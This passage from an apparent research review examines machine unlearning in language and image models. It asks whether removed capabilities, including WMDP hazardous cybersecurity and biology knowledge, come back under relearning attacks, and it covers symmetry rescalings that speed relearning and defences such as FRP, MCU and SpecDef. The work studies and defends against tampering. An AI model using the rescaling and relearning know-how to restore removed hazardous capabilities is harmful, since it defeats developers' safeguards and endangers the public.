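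Weight Dist Reg also gave odd results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. Straight after unlearning, it classified 84.4% of the forget set correctly, against 67.5% for the baseline, so its weights had moved away from the original ones without the model forgetting much. Training on the retain set then lowered its forget-set accuracy to 73.9%, whereas SCRUB's rose from 85.7% to 93.4%.

### Which weights moved

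A developer can move a model's weights far from their original values without removing a capability. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to the feed-forward layers of a language model with 14 billion weights. The noisy model was a distance of 404 from the original, compared with 443 for their unlearned version, but its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Judged by distance alone, the noisy model would look almost as durable as the unlearned one, even though the noise had removed almost nothing. This is a good argument against using distance on its own, but a weaker one against Weight Distortion, which trains on the retain set after adding noise and did lower forget-set accuracy.

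Their alternative is the forget-retain alignment gap, or FRAG, which takes account of where in the network the change falls. In a linear layer, the weight Wᵢⱼ carries the signal from input channel j to output i. Let xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ be the average size of the activation in channel j on forget-set and retain-set text. Chen and colleagues define the importance of each original weight for the two sets as

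Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| xⱼᶠ / (xⱼʳ + ε) and Rᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| xⱼʳ / (xⱼᶠ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With D as the list of squared changes that unlearning made to the weights,

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is high when two lists have their large entries in the same places.

Suppose a layer has two weights, u and v, both equal to 1. The channel feeding u has an activation of 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, while the channel feeding v has activations of 1 and 4. Ignoring ε, F is (4, ¼) and R is (¼, 4). Setting only u to zero gives D = (1, 0) and a FRAG of 0.998 − 0.062, or about 0.94. Setting both weights to zero gives D = (1, 1), which is equally similar to F and R, so FRAG is 0. Yet this indiscriminate edit moves the weights farther, a distance of √2 instead of 1.

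FRAG should predict relearning because of the way gradients pass through a linear layer. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is the error signal at output i multiplied by the activation in channel j:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ.

If a channel is inactive on retain-set text, its activation xⱼ is zero, so training on that text cannot change the weights that take it as input, and the changes made by unlearning remain. This holds only for the immediate effect of training, because changes in earlier layers may later make the channel active. The argument is also weaker when the relearning data include the forget set, which activates those channels directly.

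The same reasoning may explain why Weight Distortion works. Noise damages every weight, and training on retained images repairs the weights those images depend on. The damage would persist mainly in weights that mattered for the forgotten images. If so, distance predicted relearning in the image experiments because the methods that moved the weights furthest also disturbed the right ones, along with many others. Nobody has yet tested this explanation.

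Chen and colleagues tested how well FRAG and distance predicted recovery in 30 language models that had unlearned parts of TOFU, leaving out any that had collapsed. They measured how much each model recovered after training on the forget and retain sets together. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery. Without the models unlearned by their own method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10, and among the larger models distance had a slight positive correlation with recovery. The barrier was no use as a predictor in this test because it was zero for every model except those from one pruning method.

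FRAG did well here even though the relearning data included the forget set, the case where the argument about inactive channels is weakest. But ordinary gradient-based methods all score close to zero, so FRAG hardly distinguishes between them, and part of the correlation must come from the gap between them and the methods that prune weights. FRAG also depends heavily on how importance is defined. On the smaller models, its correlation was −0.92 with the original importance measure but +0.57 with one based on Fisher information. Given this sensitivity, FRAG should be tested on more models that weren't used to design it.

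### Pruning what the forget set uses

Forget-retain pruning (FRP) uses the same idea for unlearning. Chen and colleagues rank the weights in each row of a weight matrix by their importance for the forget set and, separately, for the retain set. A weight's score is its forget-set rank minus a multiple of its retain-set rank, plus a bonus for size. They then set the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of those in the feed-forward layers.

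In the TOFU comparison with the retrained baseline, the strongest version of FRP reached an extraction strength of only 0.147 after relearning on both sets, about half of NPO's score but still well above the baseline's. However, FRP also made the model considerably less useful in general. Before relearning, it scored 0.499 on the benchmark's utility measure, compared with 0.658 for the baseline.

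FRP also moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as NPO or RMU did, so its success does not make distance irrelevant. To separate distance from the choice of weights, Chen and colleagues compared FRP with Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons, at nearly equal distances of about 120 from the original. Extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning and by 0.049 after FRP. The choice of weights clearly matters at a given distance, although the FRP model was also less useful than the pruned one. That objection does not apply to their comparison of FRP with RMU, which matched the models' usefulness and found that FRP recovered about two to five times less. These comparisons do not establish whether an edit to the right weights would last if it moved them only as far as NPO does.

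The results on hazardous knowledge are more modest. FRP lowered the 14-billion-weight model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on the retain set afterwards left it at 41.7%. After RMU, the same training raised the score from 47.9% to 55.2%. FRP therefore removed part of the knowledge fairly durably, but 42.9% is far above the 25% expected from guessing. FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score by 12 points, a loss that many developers would not accept.

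FRP mostly buys time. Chen and colleagues let relearning on TOFU continue for ten epochs on a one-billion-weight model:

| Model | Before relearning | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained baseline | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| FRP | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |

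The FRP model and the baseline start at almost the same level, but the FRP model then relearns much faster. Judged by recovery time, FRP's removal is not permanent, though it is closer to permanent than the others.

### Flat surroundings and minor directions

A developer could also try to protect the area around the unlearned model, whatever its distance from the original. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small, hostile shift δ of the weights and train the model to withstand the worst one:

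minimise over θ: [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓᶠ(θ + δ) ] + λ ℓʳ(θ).

Here ℓᶠ is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, ℓʳ is low when it performs well on the retain set, λ balances the two, and ρ is the radius of the protected area. The worst small shift is roughly a step of length ρ straight uphill, so the bracketed term is close to

ℓᶠ(θ) + ρ ‖∇ℓᶠ(θ)‖.

The method therefore favours weights at which the model has forgotten and the surrounding loss landscape is nearly flat, so the first steps of relearning achieve little. It applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which researchers originally developed to help models generalise.

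Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and tested it on WMDP's biology questions. They report unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy, so random guessing would score 0.75.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 forget-set examples | 40 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

SAM nearly prevents recovery under the mildest relearning, but after relearning on 60 examples the model answers 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% without SAM. This would be expected if SAM protects only a small neighbourhood, since longer training can carry the model out of it. Fan and colleagues found that making the neighbourhood too large interferes with unlearning itself. Other ways of smoothing the landscape, such as averaging the loss over random shifts, also helped, but generally less. NPO alone had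 already lowered MMLU, and adding SAM lowered it only slightly further, from 44% to 42%.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* later tested SAM and found that its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability. The paper attributes fast relearning to the directions in which unlearning changes a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few principal components account for most of the variation in activations on forget-set text. Unlearning mainly changes the model along these dominant components, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor components are much more durable.

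A simplified model of training explains the difference. If the activations have variance σₖ² along component k, the share of the change that T steps of relearning reverse is approximately

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where c is a positive constant. Take cT = 3. Along a component with variance 1, relearning has reversed 95% of the change, and along one with variance 0.01 only 3%. The formula assumes that training stays in a nearly linear regime and that the relearning data share their dominant components with the forget set. By this formula, changes along the minor component are also reversible, but they take a hundred times as long.

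Minor component unlearning (MCU) subtracts the average activation and the leading components before it computes the unlearning loss. The most convincing result came from adding MCU to two existing methods used together. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original directions, and CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) filters dominant components out of the gradients. In Deeb and Roger's held-out test on the WMDP cybersecurity material, the model regained 17.0 percentage points after unlearning with these two methods alone, compared with 5.7 when MCU was added.

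About half of that improvement comes from the different starting accuracies. Accuracy rose from 20.2% to 37.2% without MCU and from 25.9% to 31.6% with it. A model that starts below the 25% expected from guessing can gain several points without recovering any knowledge. Comparing the final scores is fairer, and MCU's advantage there is 5.6 points. MMLU fell from 65.1% in the original model to 64.7%, a far smaller loss than FRP's.

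A control experiment in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* supports the explanation. Subtracting the same number of random or middle-ranking components left the gain at more than 17 points. But adding MCU to RMU alone reduced the regained accuracy on the cybersecurity questions only from 26.0 to 25.1 points, so much of the resistance depends on combining MCU with CIR.

MCU and FRP both aim for changes that training on relearning data will barely affect. FRP looks for individual weights whose input channels are barely active on the retain set, while MCU looks for combinations of activations that vary little across the forget set. The durability of both methods therefore depends on the data used for relearning, which distance from the original model does not account for.

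### A reordered copy is also far away

Symmetry creates a more basic problem for distance and barriers as predictors. In the two-neuron network, swapping the neurons produces a copy that computes the same function, yet it is 4 away from the original and separated from it by a barrier of 1. The all-zero network halfway along the line between them has lost the function completely, but it is only 2 away from the original, with a barrier of about 0.13. Both predictors therefore rank the two networks in the wrong order.

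The problem remains even if the predictors are applied only to models that have already been through unlearning. Suppose an image classifier unlearned with SCRUB regains its accuracy on the forget set after a little training on the retain set. Anyone could greatly increase the unlearned model's distance from the original by shuffling the neurons in each layer, which would probably also create a barrier between the two. The removal would be no more durable, since recovery would take exactly as long as before, because gradient descent treats a neuron the same way wherever it sits in its layer.

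FRAG is vulnerable to a different symmetry, ReLU rescaling. Someone could rescale a neuron that is active mainly on forget-set text so that its outgoing weights grow tenfold. The largest changes would then fall on weights that count as important for the forget set, so FRAG can be high even though the model has lost no capability. Rescaling also changes how flat the loss landscape looks around a model, so the protected radius in SAM has no fixed meaning either.

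The same doubt applies to the retrained baseline's barrier. Two networks trained separately can learn similar functions while neurons in the same position play different roles, in which case a straight line between the networks' weights mixes unrelated neurons. A barrier might therefore also separate the original from a second network trained on all the data, including the forget set. This makes the baseline's barrier poor evidence that a barrier indicates the forgotten images are absent.

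A better measure would be the distance to the nearest equivalent copy of the original,

min over symmetries g of ‖θᵤ − g(θ₀)‖,

which would be the same before and after someone shuffled the neurons. Even this would leave out capable weight settings that no symmetry connects to the original, and the bound on recovery time depends on those too.

The best reply to the objection is that ordinary unlearning algorithms do not reorder neurons. They start from the original weights and change them gradually, and swapping neurons would not lower the loss. Each neuron in the SCRUB model therefore still corresponds to the same neuron in the original, so a small distance indicates that training changed little. The correlations that Siddiqui and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found can hold for the models they tested without holding for every model that someone might construct.

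This reply works less well for Weight Dist Reg, which rewards distance itself. ResNets contain batch normalisation, which standardises the size of the signals in each channel, so multiplying the weights just before it by a positive constant has almost no effect on the output. The method could therefore increase distance just by enlarging those weights, and some of its measured distance may have come from this. Its resistance could still be real, because Rosati and colleagues prove that rescaling can change recovery time while leaving the function exactly as it was. But the resistance would then come from slower training rather than from removing anything.

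At least one unlearning method uses symmetries deliberately. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) defends against attackers who have a model from both before and after unlearning. The difference between the two sets of weights can reveal which examples the developer removed, and sometimes roughly what they looked like. WARP hides this signal by moving the weights in ways that preserve the model's predictions, either exactly, through symmetries, or approximately on the retain set. Across six unlearning methods, it reduced attackers' advantage in identifying removed examples by up to 92% when they could see the weights. Maheri and colleagues tested privacy attacks and not relearning, so their results do not show whether WARP slows the return of removed behaviour. If a model has been through WARP, a large distance from its original weights may come more from these added changes than from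 the unlearning.

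## The view that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Distance from the original weights is an unreliable sign that a capability has been permanently removed, partly because symmetries can change the distance without changing what the model computes. Measuring the information in a model's internal representations avoids this problem, because reordering or rescaling neurons only rearranges or stretches the representations. If they carry no information about the removed answers, neither do those of any equivalent copy. Even then, the model may relearn the subject faster than one that had never studied it.

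Rosati and colleagues published a proof in October 2026 that removing information does not guarantee slow relearning, because even equivalent copies of one model can relearn at very different speeds. The abundance of equivalent weights therefore matters because a symmetry can change how quickly training restores a lost function, even though it cannot restore the function itself.

### What mutual information measures

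Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers. The initial uncertainty is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the correct answer. If the model's representation Z of the question always reveals the answer Y, the mutual information I(Y; Z) is two bits. If Z always rules out exactly two wrong answers, I(Y; Z) is one bit, and if Z is unrelated to the answer, I(Y; Z) is zero.

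Researchers turned to such measures because a model can retain information that its outputs don't reveal. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) made an image classifier unlearn one of its ten classes by retraining only the last layer, which took 6.2 seconds. On a membership-inference test, the resulting model scored closer to the retrained baseline than models produced by five established methods did. But its earlier layers were unchanged, so they kept all their information about the forgotten class.

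*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) applies a related measure to language models that had unlearned TOFU's fictional authors. This measure, "residual knowledge", is the information that the original and unlearned models share about whether a question belongs to the forget set. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in the retrained baseline. Goel and colleagues suggest that a value near zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning". Because their estimate is a lower bound, a low value can't prove that the information is gone, though a high value is good evidence that some remains. Rosati and colleagues' argument applies even when the true value is exactly zero.

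### How a symmetry changes the pace of training

Write a linear symmetry as a matrix A, so that a network with weights Aθ computes the same function as one with weights θ. Reordering neurons and rescaling ReLU neurons both have this form. Since the functions are the same, so are the losses:

L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ.

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ), where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. Rearranged, this is

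∇L(Aθ) = A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ),

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. The two networks have the same loss but may have different gradients.

Now start gradient descent from the equivalent copy Aθ₀. The first step leads to

Aθ₀ − η A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ₀).

To compare this with training from θ₀, undo the symmetry by multiplying by A⁻¹, which leaves the function unchanged:

θ₁ = θ₀ − η A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ ∇L(θ₀).

The same thing happens at every later step. Training the equivalent copy therefore amounts to training the original weights with an extra multiplier on each update,

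P = A⁻¹A⁻ᵀ.

If A divides one group of weights by 10 and multiplies another by 10, P makes the first group's updates 100 times larger and the second group's 100 times smaller. The first group's factor of 100 is the product of two factors of 10. The gradient is ten times steeper because a small change to a weight now has ten times the effect on the output, and a change of a given size is ten times larger relative to the weight because the weight is ten times smaller.

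By the formula, reordering neurons does not change recovery time under plain gradient descent. The inverse of a reordering matrix A equals its transpose, so P = AᵀA is the identity matrix and every update stays the same. Zhao and colleagues call permutation the best-studied discrete symmetry, but only symmetries that stretch some weights and shrink others affect recovery speed.

Rescaling has a clear effect on ordinary training. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, randomly rescaled a network before training it to recognise handwritten digits. The rescaling didn't change the function the network initially computed, but the network trained far worse. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, chose the rescaling deliberately and reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 in two thirds of the usual number of epochs.

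### The limit on guarantees

A guarantee of tamper resistance would start from some measurement γ of the released model and give a minimum recovery time B(γ). If γ has the same value for all equivalent weights, so does B(γ). To be true of every copy, the guarantee can be no longer than the shortest recovery time among them:

B(γ) ≤ min over symmetries g of τ(g(θ)).

The limit applies to mutual information and to any other quantity that symmetries leave unchanged. These quantities include every score computed only from a model's outputs, such as the main scores of TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

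This limit matters in practice because copies that relearn faster can be easy to make. Rosati and colleagues point out that some rescalings need no data and take only a single pass over the weights. A realistic guarantee therefore has to allow for someone who rescales the model before training it.

However, the limit need not be low. If every equivalent copy of a model relearns slowly, a guarantee of slow relearning could still hold for that model. Rosati and colleagues therefore add an example in which recovery takes one step. The input X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct output is X, and the model's output is aX. The released model has a = 0, so its output is always zero and contains no information about X. With the loss (a − 1)²/2, the gradient at a = 0 is −1, so a single gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1. A separate set of weights handles the task that the model should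 retain, and relearning does not change those weights.

A guarantee that covers this model and training procedure, and relies only on zero information remaining, cannot rule out relearning in a single step. The example is artificial because the input already contains the answer and the step size is exactly right. It refutes a universal guarantee of slow relearning, but it is not evidence of how quickly a typical language model would relearn.

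### Equivalent removals at different speeds

A model with two weights shows both the multiplier and the limit at work. Let f(x) = abx, with the same inputs and the same target x, so the loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Its gradients are

∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a.

When ab = 0, the output is zero for every input, so it contains no information about x. Multiplying b by a number and dividing a by the same number leaves ab unchanged, so the (a, b) settings (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 0.1) are equivalent. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gives the following results.

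| Starting weights (a, b) | ab after one step | Steps until ab reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.9 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 15 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.001 | 42 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | never |

The multiplier explains the first-step figures. Going from (0, 1) to (0, 3) divides a by 3 and multiplies b by 3, so P multiplies the updates to a by 9, and ab reaches 0.9 instead of 0.1. Increasing b further does not always help, because the step can overshoot. With b = √10 (about 3.16), one step reaches ab = 1 exactly, but from (0, 5) the first step takes ab to 2.5, which is further from the target than its starting value of 0.

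At (0, 0) both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves. This setting computes the same zero function as the others, but it is not equivalent to them because rescaling leaves (0, 0) unchanged. Rosati and colleagues compare (0, 1) with (0, 0) at a step size of 1, and find that (0, 1) recovers completely in one step while (0, 0) never recovers. Mutual information is zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

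It leaves out how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. In this model, a² + b² determines the speed of relearning. It equals 9, 1, 0.01 and 0 for the four starting points, and multiplying it by the step size gives the first-step figures in the table. The equivalent for a large network is the tangent kernel, a matrix built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the trainable weights. Rosati and colleagues prove that if the kernel stays large enough in the directions that relearning needs, and the step size is suitable, the loss falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step. They can then calculate a number of steps guaranteed to be enough for recovery.

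A defender needs the opposite, a lower bound on the number of steps relearning takes. A small kernel in the released model does not provide one, because the kernel can grow during training. For example, starting from (a, b) = (0, 0.1), the kernel a² + b² grows from 0.01 to about 1.8 by the time ab passes 0.9.

The scaling of the original model's weights can affect which of these removals an unlearning method reaches. Suppose unlearning reduces (ab)²/2 in very small steps, starting from an intact model with ab = 1. The difference b² − a² then stays constant, an instance of the conserved quantities that Zhao and colleagues survey. Intact models with weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) are equivalent, and both lose the function completely. But the first approaches (0, 0), where relearning is very slow, while the second approaches (0, 1.94), where it is fast.

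### An unlearned language model and its faster copy

Transformers have a symmetry much like the one in abx. Their attention layers, which combine information from different words, multiply "query" vectors by "key" vectors, so scaling the query weights up and the key weights down by the same factor leaves the result unchanged. Rosati and colleagues used this symmetry to test an unlearned copy of BERT-Tiny, a language model with two transformer layers.

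They first trained the model to sort news articles into four topics (World, Business, Sports and Sci/Tech). They then made it unlearn World and Business by pushing its representations of those articles towards its representations of randomly chosen Sports and Sci/Tech articles. They counted the model as recovered if it reached 75% accuracy on the forgotten topics and a sufficiently low loss within 1,000 steps. In the table, the figures after ± are standard deviations over three runs.

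| Model | Accuracy on forgotten topics | Accuracy on retained topics | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 91.7% | 82.4% | 0 |
| Unlearned, three runs | 53.4% | 96.3% | 252 ± 67 |
| Unlearned, one of those runs | – | – | 280 |
| Equivalent copy of that run's model | same as above | same as above | 25 |
| Pretrained, no news training | about 50% | 34.1% | 75 ± 5 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 21.7% | more than 1,000 |

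The equivalent copy recovered 11 times faster than the model it came from. Both gave the same outputs and had the same attention scores, so a difference in information cannot explain the gap. Rosati and colleagues trained both on the same sequence of examples, tried the same three learning rates, and reported the best result for each, but they made this comparison for only one run.

Without rescaling, the unlearned model took more than three times as long to recover as the pretrained model that had never trained on the news articles. This is weak evidence that the unlearning succeeded, because the pretrained model had not learned the retained topics either and is therefore a poor substitute for a retrained baseline. The rescaled copy recovered in 25 steps and the pretrained model in 75, but this does not prove that hidden knowledge of the forgotten topics survived. The pretrained model was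 not rescaled, and rescaling might have made it recover faster too. The random-weights control shows that general pretraining helps enormously, but the experiment cannot separate that help from the effect of whatever the model kept of its news training.

Some information about the forgotten topics remained. Using a simple decoder on the last layer, Rosati and colleagues estimated that this information fell from 0.66 to 0.17 bits, slightly less than the 0.20 bits they found in a network with random weights. The experiment therefore illustrates the effect of symmetry, but not in a network with exactly zero information about the topics.

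The 11-fold gap may also be partly due to the choice of learning rates. Both versions did best at the highest of the three, so the slower one might have recovered sooner at an even higher rate. In another single-run test, six equivalent copies of a model with 14 million weights took between 865 and 1,825 steps to memorise the same random associations, only about a twofold difference. Rosati and colleagues also found that rescaling changed how quickly much larger language models relearned, including one trained on filtered data.

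### The same information, learned at different times

Symmetry is not the only way to separate information from recovery time. The order of the training data can do it too, as another small model from Rosati and colleagues shows. It has one weight θ, which is also its output, and the loss on an example with label y is (θ − y)²/2. All the training examples have the label 0 except one harmful example, whose label Y is 1 or −1 at random. Training starts at θ = 0 and goes through the examples once with step size η. The harmful example moves θ to ηY, and each example after it multiplies θ by 1 − η. If k examples follow the harmful one, the final weight is

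θ = η(1 − η)ᵏ Y.

The sign of θ always reveals Y, so the weight contains the full one bit of information about the harmful label wherever that example came in the sequence. But the size of θ depends heavily on the example's position. With ten examples and η = 0.5, θ ends at 0.5 or −0.5 if the harmful example came last, and at about 0.001 or −0.001 if it came first. If someone then trains the model on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 until θ is within 0.4 of Y, recovery takes three steps if the example originally came last and nine if it came first.

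A model that never saw the harmful example would start from exactly zero and would also need nine steps, even though it has no information about Y and the model that saw the example first has all of it. This result depends on perfectly precise weights, because after enough further examples, rounding would erase the sign of θ and the information with it.

Rosati and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a stream of ordinary text, then measured how long the model took to recover the task. Recovery tended to be quicker when the block came later. Recovery time dropped sharply near the end of the stream for news classification, but the effect was smaller for generating text from structured data. The experiment supports the claim that order affects recovery,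 but it doesn't establish that this happens when the amount of information in the weights is held fixed, because they did not measure that amount.

The order of training also affects forgetting. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, varying only the forget set's place in the order. They applied three unlearning methods that use only the forget set. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the forget set had come last. Yu and colleagues did not test relearning, but their result fits well with the Pythia experiment, and recently learned material seems harder to remove and easier to bring back.

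Two versions of a simple linear model trained on the same data in different orders provably move apart exponentially fast under gradient ascent. After enough steps, at most one of them can match a baseline model retrained without the removed data. A developer who doesn't know a model's training history therefore cannot count on gradient ascent to reproduce the baseline, let alone the time the baseline would take to relearn the capability.

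### Learning rates and optimisers

Some differences between equivalent models disappear if the person retraining them chooses a suitable learning rate (the step size η). Rosati and colleagues showed this by adding a small classifier to a frozen copy of Pythia-160M. The classifier contained a product of two matrices, AB, with A set to zero so that the classifier's internal representation held no information about the input. They multiplied B by a scale s and trained only A. They ran each setting five times and counted a run as recovered when it reached 70% validation accuracy.

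| Scale s | Median steps to recover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | more than 500 |

All these models start with identical outputs, and training at scale s with learning rate η is exactly the same as training at scale 1 with learning rate ηs². The removal seems much more durable at the smallest scale only because the effective learning rate is lower, so dividing the learning rate by s² removes the difference. The exception is s = 0, where the gradient vanishes and no learning rate allows relearning.

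This cancellation is possible because only one matrix trains. When both factors train, as in abx, P speeds up some weights and slows down others, and no single learning rate can undo both changes. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 10 makes the first step from (0, 0.1) as effective as the first step from (0, 1), bringing ab to 0.1, but the second step then takes ab to about 17.

The optimiser also matters. Most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight based on the recent size of its gradients, so the formula for P no longer applies. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2024) compares Adam with gradient descent for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a product of two small matrices. Scaling one factor by s and the other by 1/s multiplies the two parts of a gradient-descent update by s² and 1/s², but those of a simplified Adam update by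 only s and 1/s. In the abx model, Adam's first step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes ab to 0.3 from (0, 3), to 0.1 from (0, 1) and to 0.01 from (0, 0.1). The order is the same as under gradient descent, but the gaps are much smaller.

Reordering neurons makes no difference under Adam either, as *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves, but rotations do. Rotating the query and key weights leaves attention unchanged, and P is again the identity because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained rotated copies of a transformer. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. A symmetry that does not affect speed under one optimiser may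 therefore affect it under another.

Some optimisers also remove the effect of symmetry. Path-SGD, which Neyshabur and colleagues designed for this purpose, follows equivalent paths from all rescaled copies of a ReLU network. Natural gradient descent, which measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions, does so approximately for symmetries in general. With such an optimiser, rescaling would neither hinder relearning nor help it much. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length and algorithm. The holder of an open-weight model chooses all three, so a guarantee that covers only one combination offers little protection.

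### What information can still predict

Removing information may still be useful. Rosati and colleagues present their result as a limit on using information alone to certify that relearning will be slow, and say that unlearning may still slow relearning by raising the initial loss or by changing the representations and gradients. The theorem concerns the worst case, whereas a developer comparing real unlearning methods mostly wants to know which tends to last longer.

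There is reasonable evidence that models which keep more information after unlearning are usually easier to restore. Goel and colleagues compared residual knowledge with the success of attempts to reverse unlearning by fine-tuning on harmless examples. The correlation was between 0.60 and 0.71, depending on the model family, and was higher than for a standard membership-inference test.

RMU doesn't fit that conclusion well. It left the least residual knowledge of any method Goel and colleagues tried, but models unlearned with it recovered the most in Chen and colleagues' relearning test on TOFU. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two studies used models of different sizes and residual knowledge concerns which questions were in the forget set rather than their answers. Still, a developer who chose RMU for its low residual knowledge could easily have picked the method that was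 quickest to undo.

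## Rescaling the weights to resist retraining, and its limits

If equivalent copies of a model relearn at very different speeds, a developer could release one that relearns slowly. Its outputs would match the original's, but anyone who tried to retrain it would make little progress. The most developed version of this idea makes the loss landscape so steep that normal training steps overshoot.

### Why steep landscapes force small steps

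The smoothness constant L of the loss ℓ(θ) is the smallest number for which the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved in θ. L is at least as large as the sharpest curvature of the loss.

The one-weight loss (w − 1)² has a second derivative of 2 everywhere, so L = 2. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the solution by 1 − ηL. A step size of 1/L, which is 0.5 here, reaches the solution in one step. With a step size above 2/L, which is 1, each step overshoots and lands farther from the solution than it started, so training diverges. At a step size of 1.1, the distance grows by a fifth each time.

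A steep direction requires a small step size, but this slows training only if other directions are shallow. Take ℓ(u, v) = (Lu² + v²)/2, starting from u = v = 1. Gradient descent diverges along u at step sizes above 2/L, and at 1/L each step removes only a fraction 1/L of the remaining distance in v. Reducing v to a tenth of its starting value takes one step if L = 1, 230 steps if L = 100 and about 23,000 if L = 10,000.

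Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence on this effect. They start from two standard bounds. If θ* is the point that training is heading for, gradient descent with a step size of 1/L brings the size of the gradient down to ε within

(L ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ / ε)² steps.

If the loss is also convex, meaning bowl-shaped, a faster method due to Yurii Nesterov brings the loss within ε of its minimum in about

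‖θ₀ − θ*‖ √(2L/ε) steps.

No method that uses only gradients has a better worst case. Multiplying L by 100 multiplies the first figure by 10,000 and the second by 10.

Both bounds also grow with the distance to the solution, so a defender could try to increase that distance instead. Rosati and colleagues think this is unpromising, because a pretrained model is already close to good settings for most tasks and earlier attempts to push it away did not work. They may be dismissing the idea too soon, since distance worked well in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. But moving the weights far enough usually reduces general ability, whereas a symmetry can raise the curvature without changing any of the model's outputs.

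Like the tangent-kernel result, these bounds give a number of steps that is enough for recovery, but a defender needs to know the minimum number required. For example, gradient descent minimizes the loss L(w − 1)²/2 in one step of size 1/L, however large L is. Rosati and colleagues describe their method as provably slowing training, but these bounds alone do not support that claim.

### How SpecDef raises the curvature

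A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the amounts. The largest of them affects the curvature of the whole network. In a network with three layers, for instance, the effect of changing the first and third layers together depends on the second layer, which carries the signal between them. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

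σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) σ₁(W) σ(C) cos θ₁ cos θ₂.

Here H is the Hessian, W is a weight matrix such as the second layer's, and σ₁ is the largest singular value of a matrix. A and C, with singular values σ(A) and σ(C), depend on the data and the rest of the network. The cosines measure how closely the directions of the three matrices align. If the other factors are nonzero, a defender can make the curvature arbitrarily large by increasing σ₁(W).

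SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, rescales the weights in a few layers. It multiplies the largest singular values of each chosen matrix by α, and an added layer shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the outputs stay the same. The resulting network is larger than the original, and is equivalent to the original with extra layers that pass their input on unchanged. The procedure runs once, before release, and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights.

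Enlarging b in the model abx sped up relearning until the steps began to overshoot, and SpecDef rescales the weights far past that point. Starting from (a, b) = (0, 100) with a step size of 0.1, the first step takes ab from 0 to 1,000, although the target is 1, and the second takes it to about nine million.

A step size of 0.0001 would still reach the target from (0, 100) in one step. For SpecDef to protect a real model, small steps must also fail. They may fail because the capability depends on shallow directions, as v did above, or because the updates become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register. Rosati and colleagues rely mainly on the second effect. Language models stop learning below some minimum learning rate, and the researchers aim to make α so large that every rate above that minimum causes divergence.

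### Retraining the protected models

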